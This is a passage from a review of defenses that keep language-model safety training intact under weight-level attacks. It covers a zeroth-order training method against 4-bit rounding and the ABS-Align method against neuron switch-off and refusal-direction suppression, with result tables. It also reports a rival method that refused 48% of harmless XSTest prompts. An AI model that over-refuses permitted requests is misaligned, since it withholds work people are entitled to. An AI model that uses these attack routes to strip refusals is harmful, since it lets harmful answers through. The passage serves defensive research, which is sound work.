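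g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

Here β sets the distance to the two points, and the method moves the weights against g. Over many random directions, this lowers the average loss near θ, so it favors weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. For example, θ² and 10θ² are both lowest at θ = 0, but changing θ by 0.1 raises the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.1.

The measured gains were mostly small. Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits raised the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B from 10.7% to 25.7%. Ordinary safety training reduced the rounded model's rate to 14.7%, and the extra zeroth-order stage reduced it to 12.3%. Ten more steps of ordinary training helped less than ten zeroth-order steps, so the method itself seems to add some benefit. Under random noise in the weights, one of the three safety measures got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues did not report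 tests of fine-tuning or of suppressing the refusal direction, and a model that resists random changes may still be vulnerable to deliberate ones like these.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) presents ABS-Align, a training method designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and can switch off neurons or suppress the refusal direction. The method identifies the neurons whose activity differs most between similar harmful and harmless prompts. It then switches them off gradually, starting with the most important, while preference training continues to reward refusals, so the model has to learn to refuse with other neurons. The original neurons are restored at the end, and refusal no longer depends on a small group of neurons.

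The next table shows results before and after this training. The two attacks on the model's internals are scored from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a fully harmful answer). The last column gives the average success rate across ten kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Model | Refusal direction suppressed | Neurons switched off | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.71 → 0.23 | 42% → 13% |
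| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 → 0.09 | 0.79 → 0.13 | 69% → 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48% → 18% |

Preference training alone lowered Gemma's score in the neuron attack only from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50, so the choice of neurons matters. When the attacker switched off three times as many neurons, scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the original models.

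Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% on 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. But the training data included the other 150 harmless prompts from the same test, so this is weak evidence about over-refusal on unfamiliar borderline questions. In Llama 3 8B, a rival method trained specifically against suppression of the refusal direction scored nearly as well on that attack, but the resulting model refused 48% of the same harmless prompts.

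These are the strongest results so far for a post-training defense against direct edits, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. This is a large exclusion because anyone who can edit the weights can also train them, and fine-tuning defeated earlier defenses. They also did not test an attacker who removes several refusal directions at once, or any model with more than 8 billion weights.
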